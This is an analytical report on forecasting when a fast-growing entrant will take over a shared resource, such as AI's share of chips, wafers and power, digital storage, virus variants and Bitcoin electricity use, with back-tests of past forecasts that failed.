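- The record for computing in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power doubled every ten. Together these imply a gain of about 43% a year.

Dividing the growth of computing by these rates gives the growth in each resource:

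| Resource | Yearly gain in computing per unit | If computing grows ×2.5 | If computing grows ×3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | ×1.49 | ×1.7 | ×2.2 |
| Power | ×1.25 to ×1.43 | ×1.7 to ×2.0 | ×2.3 to ×2.6 |
| Wafers | ×1.35 | ×1.9 | ×2.4 |

The wafer row assumes that chip makers get the same fraction of working silicon from each wafer every year. Spending on AI chips grew by a factor of 1.6 in 2025, close to the table's 1.7, but this is a weak check because both numbers are based on the same sales estimates.

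Suppose AI uses 5% of a pool of wafers that grows by 15% a year. If AI's wafer use grows by a factor of 1.85 a year, it reaches half of the pool after 4.8 years. If a forecaster mistakenly uses the growth factor for computing, 2.5 a year, the forecast is 3.0 years.

These average rates are unreliable for any single year, because the gains arrive with each new generation of chips. Epoch AI found that computing per dollar improved by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips replaced older ones. To buy 2.5 times as much computing, companies would have to spend about 2.4 times as much in a year of 6% improvement, but 1.25 times as much in a year when computing per dollar doubled. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes a similar case from 2026, when shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65% in one quarter and the total computing power shipped doubled.

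Growth is faster still when measured by what the computing can do. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The 4.6-fold figure may help estimate growth in how much work AI can do, but it would be badly wrong as an estimate of growth in AI's demand for electricity.

Power figures can also leave out overhead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the rated power of the chips it tracks at over 10 gigawatts. Data centres draw about twice as much, because servers, cooling and other overheads also use power. Leaving out this overhead would roughly halve AI's apparent share of electricity, but it wouldn't affect the measured growth rate if overhead stays proportional to chip power.

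### How broad the total should be

If the pool is too narrow, the entrant fills it by definition, as AI chips do with high-bandwidth memory. A pool that is too broad hides real shortages. For example, a total for all the world's silicon would not reveal a shortage of N3 wafers.

A useful test of whether units belong in the same total is whether the entrant could use a unit that an incumbent gave up, and vice versa, within the forecast period. Installed AI chips pass easily. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre built by its rival xAI, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. The deal moved existing chips from one user to another. An ordinary office computer fails the test because nobody could sensibly use it to train a leading AI model.

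The right total is harder to choose for wafers because it depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates world supply in the last quarter of 2025 at 445,000 3-nanometre wafers and 640,000 5-nanometre wafers. A customer who took 100,000 3-nanometre wafers would have 22% of the 3-nanometre supply but only 9% of the combined supply. The 3-nanometre total is right for a forecast of the next few quarters, because companies cannot quickly redesign a chip for a different node. Over several years, customers can switch nodes and factories can convert their lines, so the combined total becomes more reasonable.

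AI's share can also differ greatly between the resources used to make a single chip. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre output in 2023, but most of its advanced packaging by early 2025. For memory, it is also debatable whether to measure the share in wafers or bits, because a wafer of HBM holds fewer bits than a wafer of ordinary DRAM.

The total is usually an estimate as well. Epoch estimates wafer counts by dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed price, about $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer. Its counts for 2025 were 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. If SemiAnalysis is right, any share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output calculated from Epoch's total is slightly too low.

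The numerator and denominator should also cover the same period. Epoch AI assumes that factories finish the wafers for an AI chip about ten weeks before the chip is sold. If AI's wafer use grows 1.85 times a year, dividing the wafers in this quarter's chip sales by this quarter's wafer output makes AI's share look about 11% smaller than it is. The same delay would hardly change the measured share of an incumbent that barely grows.

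### OpenAI's share of AI computing

AI computing is a good test of these choices. The entrants are a few leading AI developers, and the incumbents are all other users of AI chips, including the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates how much computing each of the five largest developers used at the end of 2025, on both owned and rented chips. The shares below assume a working world stock of 16 million H100-equivalents.

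| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million | 4% |

The 16 million figure rests on a guess that chips enter use three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, Epoch AI puts the working stock at about 12 million, which would raise OpenAI's share to about 15% and the five developers' combined share from 38% to 51%. The same five hold 31% of all 20 million sold. Whether they use most of the world's AI computing therefore depends on the delay between sale and use, which nobody has measured well.

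OpenAI's computing has grown about fourfold a year, faster than almost anything else in this report, but the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. If both rates held, OpenAI's share would grow by a third each year and would take between seven and eight years to go from 10% to 90%.

That calculation assumes that the total triples each year whatever OpenAI does. If all the other users tripled their computing each year, the ratio of OpenAI's computing to theirs would grow by a third a year, and the same shift would take about 15 years. Epoch uses the first assumption for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Starting from a combined 20%, they would hold about 80% within five years under that assumption, but about 51% under the second.

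Neither version is a sudden shift. If OpenAI quadrupled every year, as it does in both versions, while the other users grew by 10%, its share would go from 10% to 90% in about three and a half years.

The other users' computing would also keep growing for a long time. If the total triples each year and OpenAI's computing quadruples, the others' computing stops growing only when OpenAI's share reaches the marginal threshold of 200% ÷ 300%, or 67%. Starting from 10%, that would take more than six years. Such growth could hardly last that long, because tripling every year for seven and a half years would multiply the world's stock by about 4,000.

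Even the gap of a third rests on very little data. Measured against all chips sold, OpenAI's share was roughly 6% at the end of both 2023 and 2024, so the world's stock grew about as fast as OpenAI's computing in 2024. The share then rose to nearly 9% in 2025. Epoch warns that there is too little evidence for a stable trend.

### Checking the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, Dean forecast a faster concentration. The world's stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, and the leading company's share by a factor of about 1.5 a year, from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. Dean used OpenAI as the leading company for illustration.

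The table below compares this with the 2026 data. Dean's share for 2025 is an interpolation. The later projection for the world assumes that sales grow 2.5-fold each year. The later projection for OpenAI assumes that it will have 12 gigawatts of data centres by the end of 2027 and that computing per watt will rise by a third each year. The 12-gigawatt figure is Epoch AI's reading of an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts. All shares are of chips sold.

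| | Dean's forecast | 2026 estimates and projection |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.4 million (8%) | 1.7 million (9%) |
| World stock, end of 2027 | 100 million | about 135 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2027 | 20 million (20%) | about 20 million (14%) |

So far, Dean's forecast of computing has been slightly too low for both OpenAI and the world. If OpenAI's plans work out, it will have almost exactly the computing Dean predicted for 2027, but its share will be well below the prediction because the world total has grown faster than Dean expected. Its share would have grown by a little under 30% a year from the end of 2025, close to Epoch's one third and well below Dean's 50%.

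## Estimating growth from early data

OpenAI's year-end share of AI computing sold was about 6% in both 2023 and 2024 and nearly 9% in 2025. A straight line through the log odds of the last two shares reaches 50% in 2031. A line fitted to all three reaches it in late 2036, and a line through the first two never does. The results differ because three yearly figures barely constrain the growth rate, not because of any error in applying the formula.

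### Fitting the line

Fisher and Pry plotted the ratio of new to old on a logarithmic scale and extended the straight line. Forecasters can still do much the same thing, with a few checks added:

1. Convert each share to log odds, ln(share ÷ (1 − share)), and plot the results against time.
2. Fit a straight line by least squares, the method that minimises the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. If the line is a + b × t, then b is the logarithm of relative growth, and the crossover falls at t = −a ÷ b.
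3. On a second chart, plot the logarithms of the amounts that the entrant and the incumbents use, and fit a line to each.
4. Repeat the fit without each point in turn, then with the shares moved to the ends of their margins of error. Report the earliest and latest crossover dates that result.
5. Hide the most recent third of the data, fit the line to the rest, and compare the forecast with what happened.

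The third step provides the growth rates needed to calculate the marginal threshold, since a series of shares doesn't contain them. If the log odds bend, it also shows whether the entrant's growth rate changed or the incumbents' did.

The range of crossover dates is usually lopsided, because the time to crossover is inversely proportional to the slope. Suppose an entrant holds 5% and its ratio to the incumbents grows by between 25% and 75% a year. At the middle rate of 50%, the crossover is 7.3 years away. At 75% it comes two years sooner, and at 25% it comes six years later.

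### A back-test on the world's stored information

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated how much information people could store between 1986 and 2007 on media ranging from books, vinyl records and video cassettes to hard disks and memory cards. To add up capacity across these media, they measured each one in bits, assuming its contents were compressed with the best software available in 2007. Digital formats accounted for 25% of total capacity in 2000 and 94% in 2007.

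The ratio of digital to analogue storage therefore rose from 0.33 to 15.7, a 47-fold increase in seven years, or a factor of 1.73 a year. The log odds went from −1.10 to +2.75, and a straight line between them crosses zero at almost exactly 2002. Hilbert (2017), in *Information Quantity*, also dates the "beginning of the digital age" to 2002.

This test was easy to pass because the crossover lies between the two data points, so the line only has to interpolate, not forecast. Even a straight line through the raw percentages, with no theory behind it, gives the middle of 2002. Hilbert's date may not be an independent check either, since he estimated compression rates only at seven-year intervals and probably had to interpolate too.

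A fair test uses only the data for 1986 and 1993. The usual figure for the digital share in 1993 is 3%, as in *Digital sustainability*, and Hilbert puts the 1986 share at less than 1%. We can calculate more exact shares from the growth rates in Hilbert (2014), *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by...*. Digital storage grew by 59.0% a year from 1986 to 1993 and again from 1993 to 2000, when it held a quarter of the total of 54 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Working backwards from these figures gives a digital share of 3.3% of 16 exabytes in 1993 and 0.8% of 2.6 exabytes in 1986.

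A forecaster with those two shares would have found the ratio growing by 23% a year and predicted a crossover in 2009, seven years late. They would have forecast a share of 13% for 2000, about half the true figure, and 38% instead of 94% for 2007. Rounding both early shares to the nearest whole percentage point, 1% and 3%, delays the predicted crossover to almost 2015.

| Data used | Yearly growth of the ratio | Crossover |
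|---|---|---|
| 1986 and 1993 | 23% | 2009 |
| 1986, 1993 and 2000 | 31% | 2004 |
| 1993 and 2000 | 39% | 2003 |
| 2000 and 2007 (interpolation) | 73% | 2002 |

The forecasts improve as the crossover gets closer, partly because the extrapolation is shorter. The ratio's growth rate also rose steadily, so the log odds never followed a straight line.

### Why the storage forecast failed

Digital storage grew steadily, at 59.0%, 59.0% and then 54.7% a year in the three periods, so it was not the source of the problem. Extending the 1986 to 1993 rate for another 14 years predicts 347 exabytes in 2007. The actual figure was about 290, which is closer than most technology forecasts get over 14 years.

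Analogue storage grew 29% a year from 1986 to 1993 and 15% a year from 1993 to 2000, then shrank by about 10% a year. Extending the 1986–1993 rate to 2007 predicts 556 exabytes, but the true figure was about 19. The share forecast therefore used a very poor estimate of the incumbents, though its estimate of the entrant was good.

Most of the early analogue growth was videotape. Hilbert (2014), in *What Is the Content of the World's Technologically Mediated Information and Communication Capacity*, reports that analogue videotape held 58% of all stored information in 1986, 86% in 1993 and 72% in 2000. Videotape capacity grew by about 37% a year from 1986 to 1993, while all other analogue storage grew by about 7%. The incumbents therefore included a technology that was itself booming.

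Leaving videotape out of the total changes the forecast considerably. The digital share is then about 2% in 1986 and 23% in 1993, and extrapolating from those figures puts the crossover in 1996. By 2000 the share was close to 90%, and interpolating between 1993 and 2000 puts the actual crossover in the middle of 1995, about half a year earlier than forecast.

Videotape should arguably be left out. The previous section's test for a pool was whether the entrant could use what an incumbent gave up, and digital formats weren't yet replacing video cassettes. In 2000, 98% of stored video was still analogue. DVDs and hard disks then took over, and 90% of video was digital by 2007. The smooth rise in the overall share therefore contains two substitutions, one centred on the mid-1990s and the other about a decade later.

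This argument is much easier to find in hindsight, though. Anyone who can redefine the total after seeing the result can make almost any forecast look right. A forecaster in 1993 would have needed to publish the narrower total in advance and explain why video was different.

The estimates also measure installed capacity rather than the amount of data stored. Hilbert and López (2012) explain in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* that nobody had reliable statistics on how full people's disks and tapes were. If digital media were typically half as full as analogue ones, the true ratio was half the published ratio throughout, and the crossover came about 15 months later. A constant error of this kind doesn't affect the slope.

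Forecasts of the whole pool can also fail. Hilbert told Scientific American, in *Down in the Data Dumps*, that growth had been fairly stable, with storage capacity doubling about every three years, and that he was confident extrapolating for a couple more years. Extending that rate from 2007 to 2014, which is further than he proposed, gives about 1,500 exabytes, but his later estimate for 2014 was 4,600. Some of the gap may come from changes in method, because the later estimate drew on a mix of other estimates.

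### Virus variants

Virus variants come much closer to meeting the method's assumptions. In the Moscow samples, Omicron took 38 days to pass half of new cases, close to the 42 days the formula gave.

Researchers measured the growth rates behind that figure after the event, so this is a back-test, not a forecast published at the time. But a forecaster would not have needed to wait long to estimate them. Suppose Omicron made up 1% of samples when testing first detected it, and its share rose to 50% on day 38, following a straight line in log-odds. Its share would have been 2.3% after one week, 5.2% after two and 11% after three.

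With 1,000 sequenced samples a week, sampling error makes the first log odds uncertain by about 0.32 and the fourth by 0.10, so the fit should give the later weeks more weight. On day 21, when the variant still accounts for only one case in nine, a weighted line through the four points gives the crossover date to within about two days either way.

Several things make viruses unusually easy to forecast:

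- The new variant's advantage is roughly constant over a few weeks, because it comes mostly from the virus itself and from a level of immunity that changes slowly.
- Both variants infect the same population, so lockdowns, holidays and cold weather affect both and largely cancel out in the ratio.
- Nobody has to build a factory before a virus can spread.
- Laboratories can assign nearly every sample to one variant or another, with no argument about units.

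The ratio also doubles about every six days in this example, so three weeks of samples cover more than three doublings. Covering that many in an ordinary industry can take a decade of yearly statistics.

### Growth that slows from the start

Many new products don't grow exponentially even at the beginning. In *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems*, Ching Jin and colleagues compared how well different curves fit the early growth of each new arrival in four kinds of substitution. They scored the curves with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. In most cases, a power law scored better than both an exponential curve and an S-curve.

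| Data | New arrivals | Years | Power law fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile handsets, from 3.6 million users | 885 models | 2006–2014 | 98.6% |
| Cars sold in North America | 126 models | 2010–2016 | 83.5% |
| Popular iPhone apps | 2,672 apps | 2016 | 79.6% |
| Scientific fields | 6,399 fields | 1980–2018 | 74.1% |

Jin and colleagues tested their procedure for bias against exponentials by running it on 168 cases of pandemic flu in the United States, and the exponential fit better, as it should have. But a power law can fit better than an exponential without fitting well. When they kept only the curves that followed a power law very closely, with an R² above 0.99, between 27% and 38% of each data set remained.

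In a power law, size is proportional to age raised to a fixed exponent. With an exponent of 3, a product grows eightfold from year 1 to year 2, eightfold again by year 4, and eightfold again by year 8. The percentage growth rate is roughly the exponent divided by the product's age, so it falls every year. Jin and colleagues found that exponents vary from product to product and are mostly not whole numbers, so forecasters have no standard correction to apply.

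Their phone records suggest an explanation. The chance that someone switches to a given handset rises in proportion to the number of people who already use it, which by itself would produce exponential growth. But the chance also falls in proportion to the handset's age, because competing models keep arriving at a steady rate. A third factor, the handset's appeal to owners of each older model, determines the exponent. Eventually the handset becomes obsolete and its number of users falls.

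A straight line fitted to this kind of growth always predicts the crossover too early. Suppose the ratio of a new product to everything else starts at 1 to 1,000 in year 1 and grows with the cube of the product's age. It reaches 1 to 1, a share of 50%, in year 10. A forecaster who draws a line through the two latest yearly figures gets these dates:

| Forecast made in | Share so far | Forecast crossover |
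|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 2.6% | Year 6.0 |
| Year 5 | 11% | Year 8.1 |
| Year 7 | 26% | Year 9.3 |

The forecast date keeps moving later. In the storage example it moved earlier, from 2009 to 2003. Either pattern is a sign that relative growth isn't constant, and an analyst can check for either one by repeating the forecast with longer and longer stretches of old data.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that they made up 7%, 19%, 27% and 35% of the stock of AI computing in their first four quarters. A line through the first two figures predicts a crossover before the end of the third quarter of 2025, when the actual share was 35%. A power law with an exponent of about 1.45, starting from the first quarter's share, gives 17%, 27% and 36% for the next three quarters and a crossover in early 2026. Four points aren't enough to show that the curve is a power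 law, because other slowing curves would fit them too.

It is less clear that AI as a whole should follow this pattern. The explanation depends on a product ageing while newer rivals appear, as happens with a handset or a generation of chips. When a newer AI chip replaces Blackwell, AI's use of wafers doesn't fall, because the new chip is also an AI chip. The power-law finding is therefore a strong reason to distrust early forecasts for one product or company, but a weaker reason to distrust them for a whole category. Digital storage as a category grew almost perfectly exponentially for two decades, even as individual formats were replaced.

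### Ceilings that early data don't reveal

Using log odds assumes that the entrant can eventually take the whole pool. Fisher and Pry explicitly assumed that a substitution will go to completion once it has reached a few percent. Early data can't show whether this is true. The table compares an entrant that can take everything with one that can never take more than 30%. The first entrant's share, divided by the incumbents' share, doubles every year. The second entrant's share, divided by the share it can still gain before reaching 30%, grows by a factor of 2.1 a year.

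| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 14% | 12% |
| 5 | 24% | 18% |
| 6 | 39% | 22% |
| 7 | 56% | 26% |

For the first three years the two shares differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points, and no one measures shares of chips or electricity that precisely. The curves separate clearly only around the second entrant's inflection point, at a 15% share, where its yearly gains stop increasing. Before then, software can estimate the ceiling along with the growth rate, but small errors in the data can change the estimate to almost any value.

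An analyst has to set the ceiling from outside knowledge, such as which incumbents would pay any price to keep their supply, and can then replace the log odds with ln(share ÷ (ceiling − share)) and fit the line again. The exact ceiling often matters less than one might expect. If an entrant has a 5% share and this ratio doubles every year, it would reach 50% in 4.2 years with no ceiling and in 4.6 years with a ceiling of 80%. With a ceiling of 45% it would never reach 50%, though it might still pass the marginal threshold and displace incumbents.

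### How much data a forecast needs

Noticing a bend takes at least three points, because two always lie on a straight line, and holding out some of the data for a test takes more. The number of doublings also matters. The next table shows the typical error in a crossover date, assuming that an entrant has just reached 5%, each yearly share is wrong by about 10% of its own value, and growth is constant. The true date would fall outside these margins about one time in three.

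| Yearly observations | Ratio doubles yearly, crossover 4.2 years away | Ratio grows 22% a year, crossover 14.7 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.5 years | ±5.6 years |
| 5 | ±0.3 years | ±2.7 years |
| 8 | ±0.2 years | ±1.4 years |

Three observations of the fast entrant give a better estimate of the crossover date than eight of the slow one. Both sets cover about two doublings, but the slow entrant's crossover is more than three times as far away.

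A reasonable rule of thumb is to require at least five observations covering at least three doublings of the ratio, and to forecast no further ahead than the data reach back. The 1993 storage forecast met none of these conditions. It used two observations, spanning seven years and about two doublings, to predict 16 years ahead. In 2000 there were still only three observations, but they covered more than five doublings, and the forecasts were wrong by one to three years. OpenAI's three year-end shares cover only about six tenths of a doubling, so they can't support any estimate of a crossover date.

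Fast substitutions leave little time to collect this much data. If the ratio doubles every year, the entrant goes from 1% to 10% in about three and a half years, so yearly statistics provide four points at most. Quarterly figures help, but twelve of them give a less reliable estimate of growth than twelve yearly figures, because they cover only three years and neighbouring quarters often share the same errors. For instance, a late product launch can depress several quarters in a row.

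Even when a fit to past shares gives a long, perfectly straight line, its slope combines several causes that can change separately. In Mercure's model, the speed of a changeover depends on which technology investors prefer, how long existing equipment lasts, and how quickly the industry can build more of the new kind. If investors chose the new technology because of a subsidy or cheap credit, the slope will change when that support ends, and more years of earlier data won't help predict when that will happen.

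## Conditions for a shift, and forecasts that failed

A growth rate measured from past data is worth extending only while the things that produced it stay in place. For an entrant to take over a pool on schedule, five conditions have to hold:

1. Its growth persists. Whatever drives demand has to last through several more doublings, and somebody has to keep paying for them.
2. Efficiency doesn't outrun demand. If each unit of work needs less of the resource every year, the amount of work can soar while use of the resource stays flat.
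3. Supply can't expand in time. If suppliers can add capacity as fast as the entrant wants it, incumbents lose share but keep everything they had.
4. The entrant can outbid the incumbents. Once the pool is full, each extra unit has to come from somebody who already uses it.
5. Both can use the same supply. An entrant takes nothing from incumbents by using units that they couldn't have used anyway.

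Forecasts about computing have gone wrong on every one of these. Most of the well-documented cases concern electricity.

### Half of the electric grid

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" in Forbes. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article with the long quarrel that followed. Huber and Mills estimated that the Internet used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of US electricity, and that all computers and chips together used about 13%, including the power needed to make them. They thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would power the digital economy within a decade.

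They gave no calculation for that last step, but it's easy to reconstruct one. Mills told the energy analyst Amory Lovins that his model put all computers at about 6% of US electricity in 1995. Going from 6% to 13% in four years means the ratio of computers' electricity use to all other use grew 24% a year, and at that rate the crossover comes about nine years later. The forecast therefore roughly matches a straight line through the log odds, although both points came from the same model.

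The forecast fits badly with another figure in the article. Huber and Mills said that total US electricity use was growing by about 3% a year, and that computers accounted for more than half of the growth. At that rate, total use grows by 34% in a decade. Even if computers had accounted for all of that growth, their share would have risen only from 13% to 35%. For computers to reach half, either other electricity use had to fall by almost a quarter or total use had to grow by nearly 6% a year. Given the article's title, Huber and Mills presumably expected the faster growth.

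The starting figure was also far too high. In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) reviewed each item in the report behind the article.

| Internet-related use | Mills's estimate, TWh | Corrected estimate, TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 |
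| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 |
| Making the equipment | 29 | 6.0 |
| Total | 295 | 36 |

The errors were mundane. Mills assumed that a typical mainframe draws 125 kilowatts, plus another 125 for cooling. The laboratory where Koomey worked had just installed one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which drew 150 kilowatts. An IBM mainframe of the time probably drew about 3.2 kilowatts, which Koomey and colleagues quadrupled to cover disks and other attachments, then raised by half for cooling. To estimate the number of web servers, Mills used a count of websites, although one server can host dozens of sites. He also assumed that a PC and its accessories draw 1,000 watts, five times the figure that Koomey and colleagues considered generous.

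The memo deliberately left the growth forecast alone and described its own numbers as preliminary. But correcting the starting share is enough to weaken the forecast considerably. Later research, which Koomey summarises in *Talking Sense About Bitcoin Electricity Use*, put the Internet at 1% of US electricity in 2000 and all computers at 3%. For computers to go from 13% to half in ten years, the ratio of their electricity use to all other use had to grow by 21% a year. Starting from 3%, about a quarter of the earlier figure, the same growth rate would bring computers to 17% after ten years and to half after 18, eight years later than forecast.

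The real outcome was much lower than 17%. *Data centers continue to proliferate while their energy use plateaus* (Chao, 2016) reports that US data centres levelled off in 2010 at just under 2% of the country's electricity and were still there six years later. That figure leaves out PCs in homes and offices, so it isn't directly comparable with the 13%, but the difference in scope is far too small to explain a gap of 48 percentage points.

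### When efficiency keeps up

Lovins had argued from the start that the forecast ignored efficiency. In Mills and Lovins he points to lower-voltage chips, more efficient disk drives and flat screens, and adds that the trend towards efficiency would strengthen if digital devices used over $100 billion of electricity a year. As an entrant grows, its bill rises, and so does the incentive to economise.

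The next decade was a good test of this. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) adds up the world's data-centre equipment and the power it used. Koomey, a co-author, lists the results for 2010 to 2018 in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). The number of compute instances, software machines that can share one physical server, rose 6.5-fold. Data traffic rose 11-fold and storage capacity 26-fold. Electricity use rose about 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh.

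The number of compute instances in data centres grew by 26% a year, and the number run per kilowatt-hour grew by 25%, so their electricity use grew by only 0.7% a year. World electricity use was growing by a few percent a year, so data centres' share of it fell despite the rapid growth in computing.

Several improvements multiplied together to produce that 25%. Servers needed a quarter as much energy for the same computation, and each workload needed a fifth as many servers, mainly because companies stopped running one application per machine. Storage drives used just over a tenth as much energy per terabyte. Cooling and other overheads shrank too, as work moved from company server rooms to hyperscale data centres.

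Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, explain how other analysts missed this. There were no official statistics on data-centre energy use, and a proper count of equipment took years, so analysts scaled up old electricity figures in line with internet traffic or investment. Scaling the 2010 figure by traffic alone would give about 2,100 TWh for 2018, ten times the real number. Few estimates were that high, but some widely quoted extrapolations showed electricity use doubling since 2010, and the IEA recalls headlines about a "tsunami of data" that could consume a fifth of the world's electricity by 2025.

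Efficiency may not keep up in future. Masanet and colleagues thought the remaining potential could absorb one more doubling of demand after 2018, but demand growing at 26% a year doubles in three years. Dale Sartor, an engineer quoted in Berkeley Lab's *Data Centers Successful in Energy Efficiency Measures* (2020), said that most of the gains came from the shift to big operators. Those gains can't be repeated once companies have moved their work out of inefficient server rooms.

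Lovins (2025) draws on the 1999 episode to warn that an AI electricity bubble could lead to overbuilding worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He says that AI's technical efficiency quadruples roughly every year. Computing per watt has improved far more slowly than that, so most of the gain would have to come from better software. Whatever the actual gain, demand grew faster, since the rated power of the AI chips sold roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. This is the opposite of what happened from 2010 to 2018. Lovins may still be right about the bubble, but the earlier plateau is weak evidence for a bubble now.

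### Growth that stops

In the mid-1990s, UUNet, the first commercial internet provider, reported that its traffic was doubling every 100 days. This was true for a short time. According to research by Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko that Koomey describes, traffic then doubled only about once a year for almost all the rest of the decade. Executives, analysts and journalists kept repeating the old figure, and in 1999 Huber and Mills claimed that web traffic was doubling every three months. Over three years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 2,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by 8. Telephone and network companies laid optical fibre for growth closer to the 2,000-fold figure, and as late as 2003 they were using only a tiny fraction of it.

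Bitcoin is a more extreme case. It is a digital currency without a central bank, so a network of computers, called miners, checks and records the transactions. Miners race to solve a mathematical puzzle, and about every ten minutes one of them wins new bitcoins and the transaction fees. The software makes the puzzle harder when more machines join, so adding machines uses more electricity without producing more bitcoins.

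On 11 December 2017 Newsweek ran the headline "Bitcoin Mining On Track To Consume All Of The World's Energy By 2020". Koomey's *A partial list of articles on Bitcoin electricity use* includes dozens of articles from those weeks, among them this one and a Bloomberg article from four days earlier that said Bitcoin wouldn't boil the oceans. Jezard (2017), in *In 2020 Bitcoin will consume more power than the world does today*, gives the figures behind the claim. Mining used 33 TWh a year and was growing by 25% a month, so it would pass US electricity use in 2019 and world use by 2020.

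The arithmetic checks out. World electricity use was about 21,200 TWh, or 642 times as much, and at 25% a month a 642-fold increase takes 29 months, which leads to May 2020. (Newsweek's "energy" should have been "electricity", which is only part of the energy people use.)

The forecast's main weakness was its growth rate. Koomey compares two independent estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use, and both show roughly fourfold growth between late February 2017 and mid-January 2018, or about 14% a month. At that rate, the forecast date moves from May 2020 to early 2022. The two estimates also differ by more than a factor of two in level, but halving the starting figure delays the forecast based on 25% monthly growth by only about three months. With growth this fast, the forecast depends almost entirely on how long the growth lasts. The main error in the Huber and Mills forecast, by contrast, was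 the starting level.

### Who pays for the next doubling

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's model assumes that bitcoin miners run a machine only while its revenue covers its electricity cost. Their total revenue is the number of new bitcoins times the price, plus fees, and more computing does not increase the number of new bitcoins. Electricity use therefore has a ceiling, which rises and falls with the bitcoin price.

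The most widely quoted estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use assumed that miners spend 60% of their revenue on electricity, at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. On those assumptions, 33 TWh a year corresponds to $1.65 billion of electricity and $2.75 billion of revenue. Buying the whole world's electricity at 5 cents would cost about $1.06 trillion a year. The forecast therefore required miners' revenue to rise nearly 400-fold in two and a half years, even if they spent all of it on electricity. Outbidding every other user would also have pushed the price above 5 cents, so the revenue needed was far higher.

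What happened instead was that the price of bitcoin fell by 80% between December 2017 and December 2018. IEA's *Bitcoin energy use* puts mining's consumption in 2018 at about 45 TWh. By 1 January 2021, when the world was supposed to have run out of electricity, Neumueller (2022) has it at 96 TWh a year, and even this was probably too high. Cambridge researchers later cut their estimate for 2021 as a whole from 104 to 89 TWh, according to Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?*

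Mining's electricity use did keep growing. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge study* (2025) reports 138 TWh, about 0.5% of world consumption and three times the 2018 figure. Tripling in about seven years is rapid for any user of electricity, but the forecast was for a tripling every five months. Efficiency gains also helped limit the growth. Neumueller finds that the network's computing speed rose by 76% between January 2021 and September 2022 while its electricity use fell slightly.

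Unlike miners, AI companies don't have a total revenue fixed in advance, and more computing may let them sell more. As with miners, the question is how much money the entrant would have to be spending at the forecast date and where it would come from.

### Supply that nobody else could use

Some of the electricity that miners did use would otherwise have gone to waste. In 2019 the IEA estimated that 60% to 70% of Bitcoin mining was in China, and about 80% of that in Sichuan, so about half of the world's mining was in one province. Sichuan had more hydropower than it could always use or send to the cities on the coast, and miners could use that surplus without taking electricity from anyone else. Dividing Bitcoin's use by the world total therefore overstates how much electricity it took from other users.

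Electricity grids are many pools with limited connections between them, which can make a shift more or less likely. The IEA notes that cryptocurrency miners move quickly to places with cheap power and can cause supply problems there. An entrant that uses only 0.2% of the world's electricity can overwhelm the supply of a small town.

Bitcoin mining equipment separated from the common supply in a similar way. In 2009 hobbyists mined bitcoins on the ordinary processors of their PCs. From late 2010 they used graphics cards, which put them in competition with gamers. By the middle of 2012 they were moving to chips designed only for mining. After that, adding Bitcoin miners no longer reduced the supply of graphics cards for gamers, although the new chips still needed factory capacity. A forecast extrapolated from Bitcoin's share of graphics cards in 2011 would have missed this change.

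### Why supply lags

High prices encourage suppliers to expand, so a shortage can last only as long as expansion takes. Epoch AI estimates the lead times between an AI developer's decision to get more computing and the point when it can use the new capacity. The more computing the developer wants, the further back in the supply chain suppliers have to build.

| What has to happen | Size of the developer's investment | Lead time |
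|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

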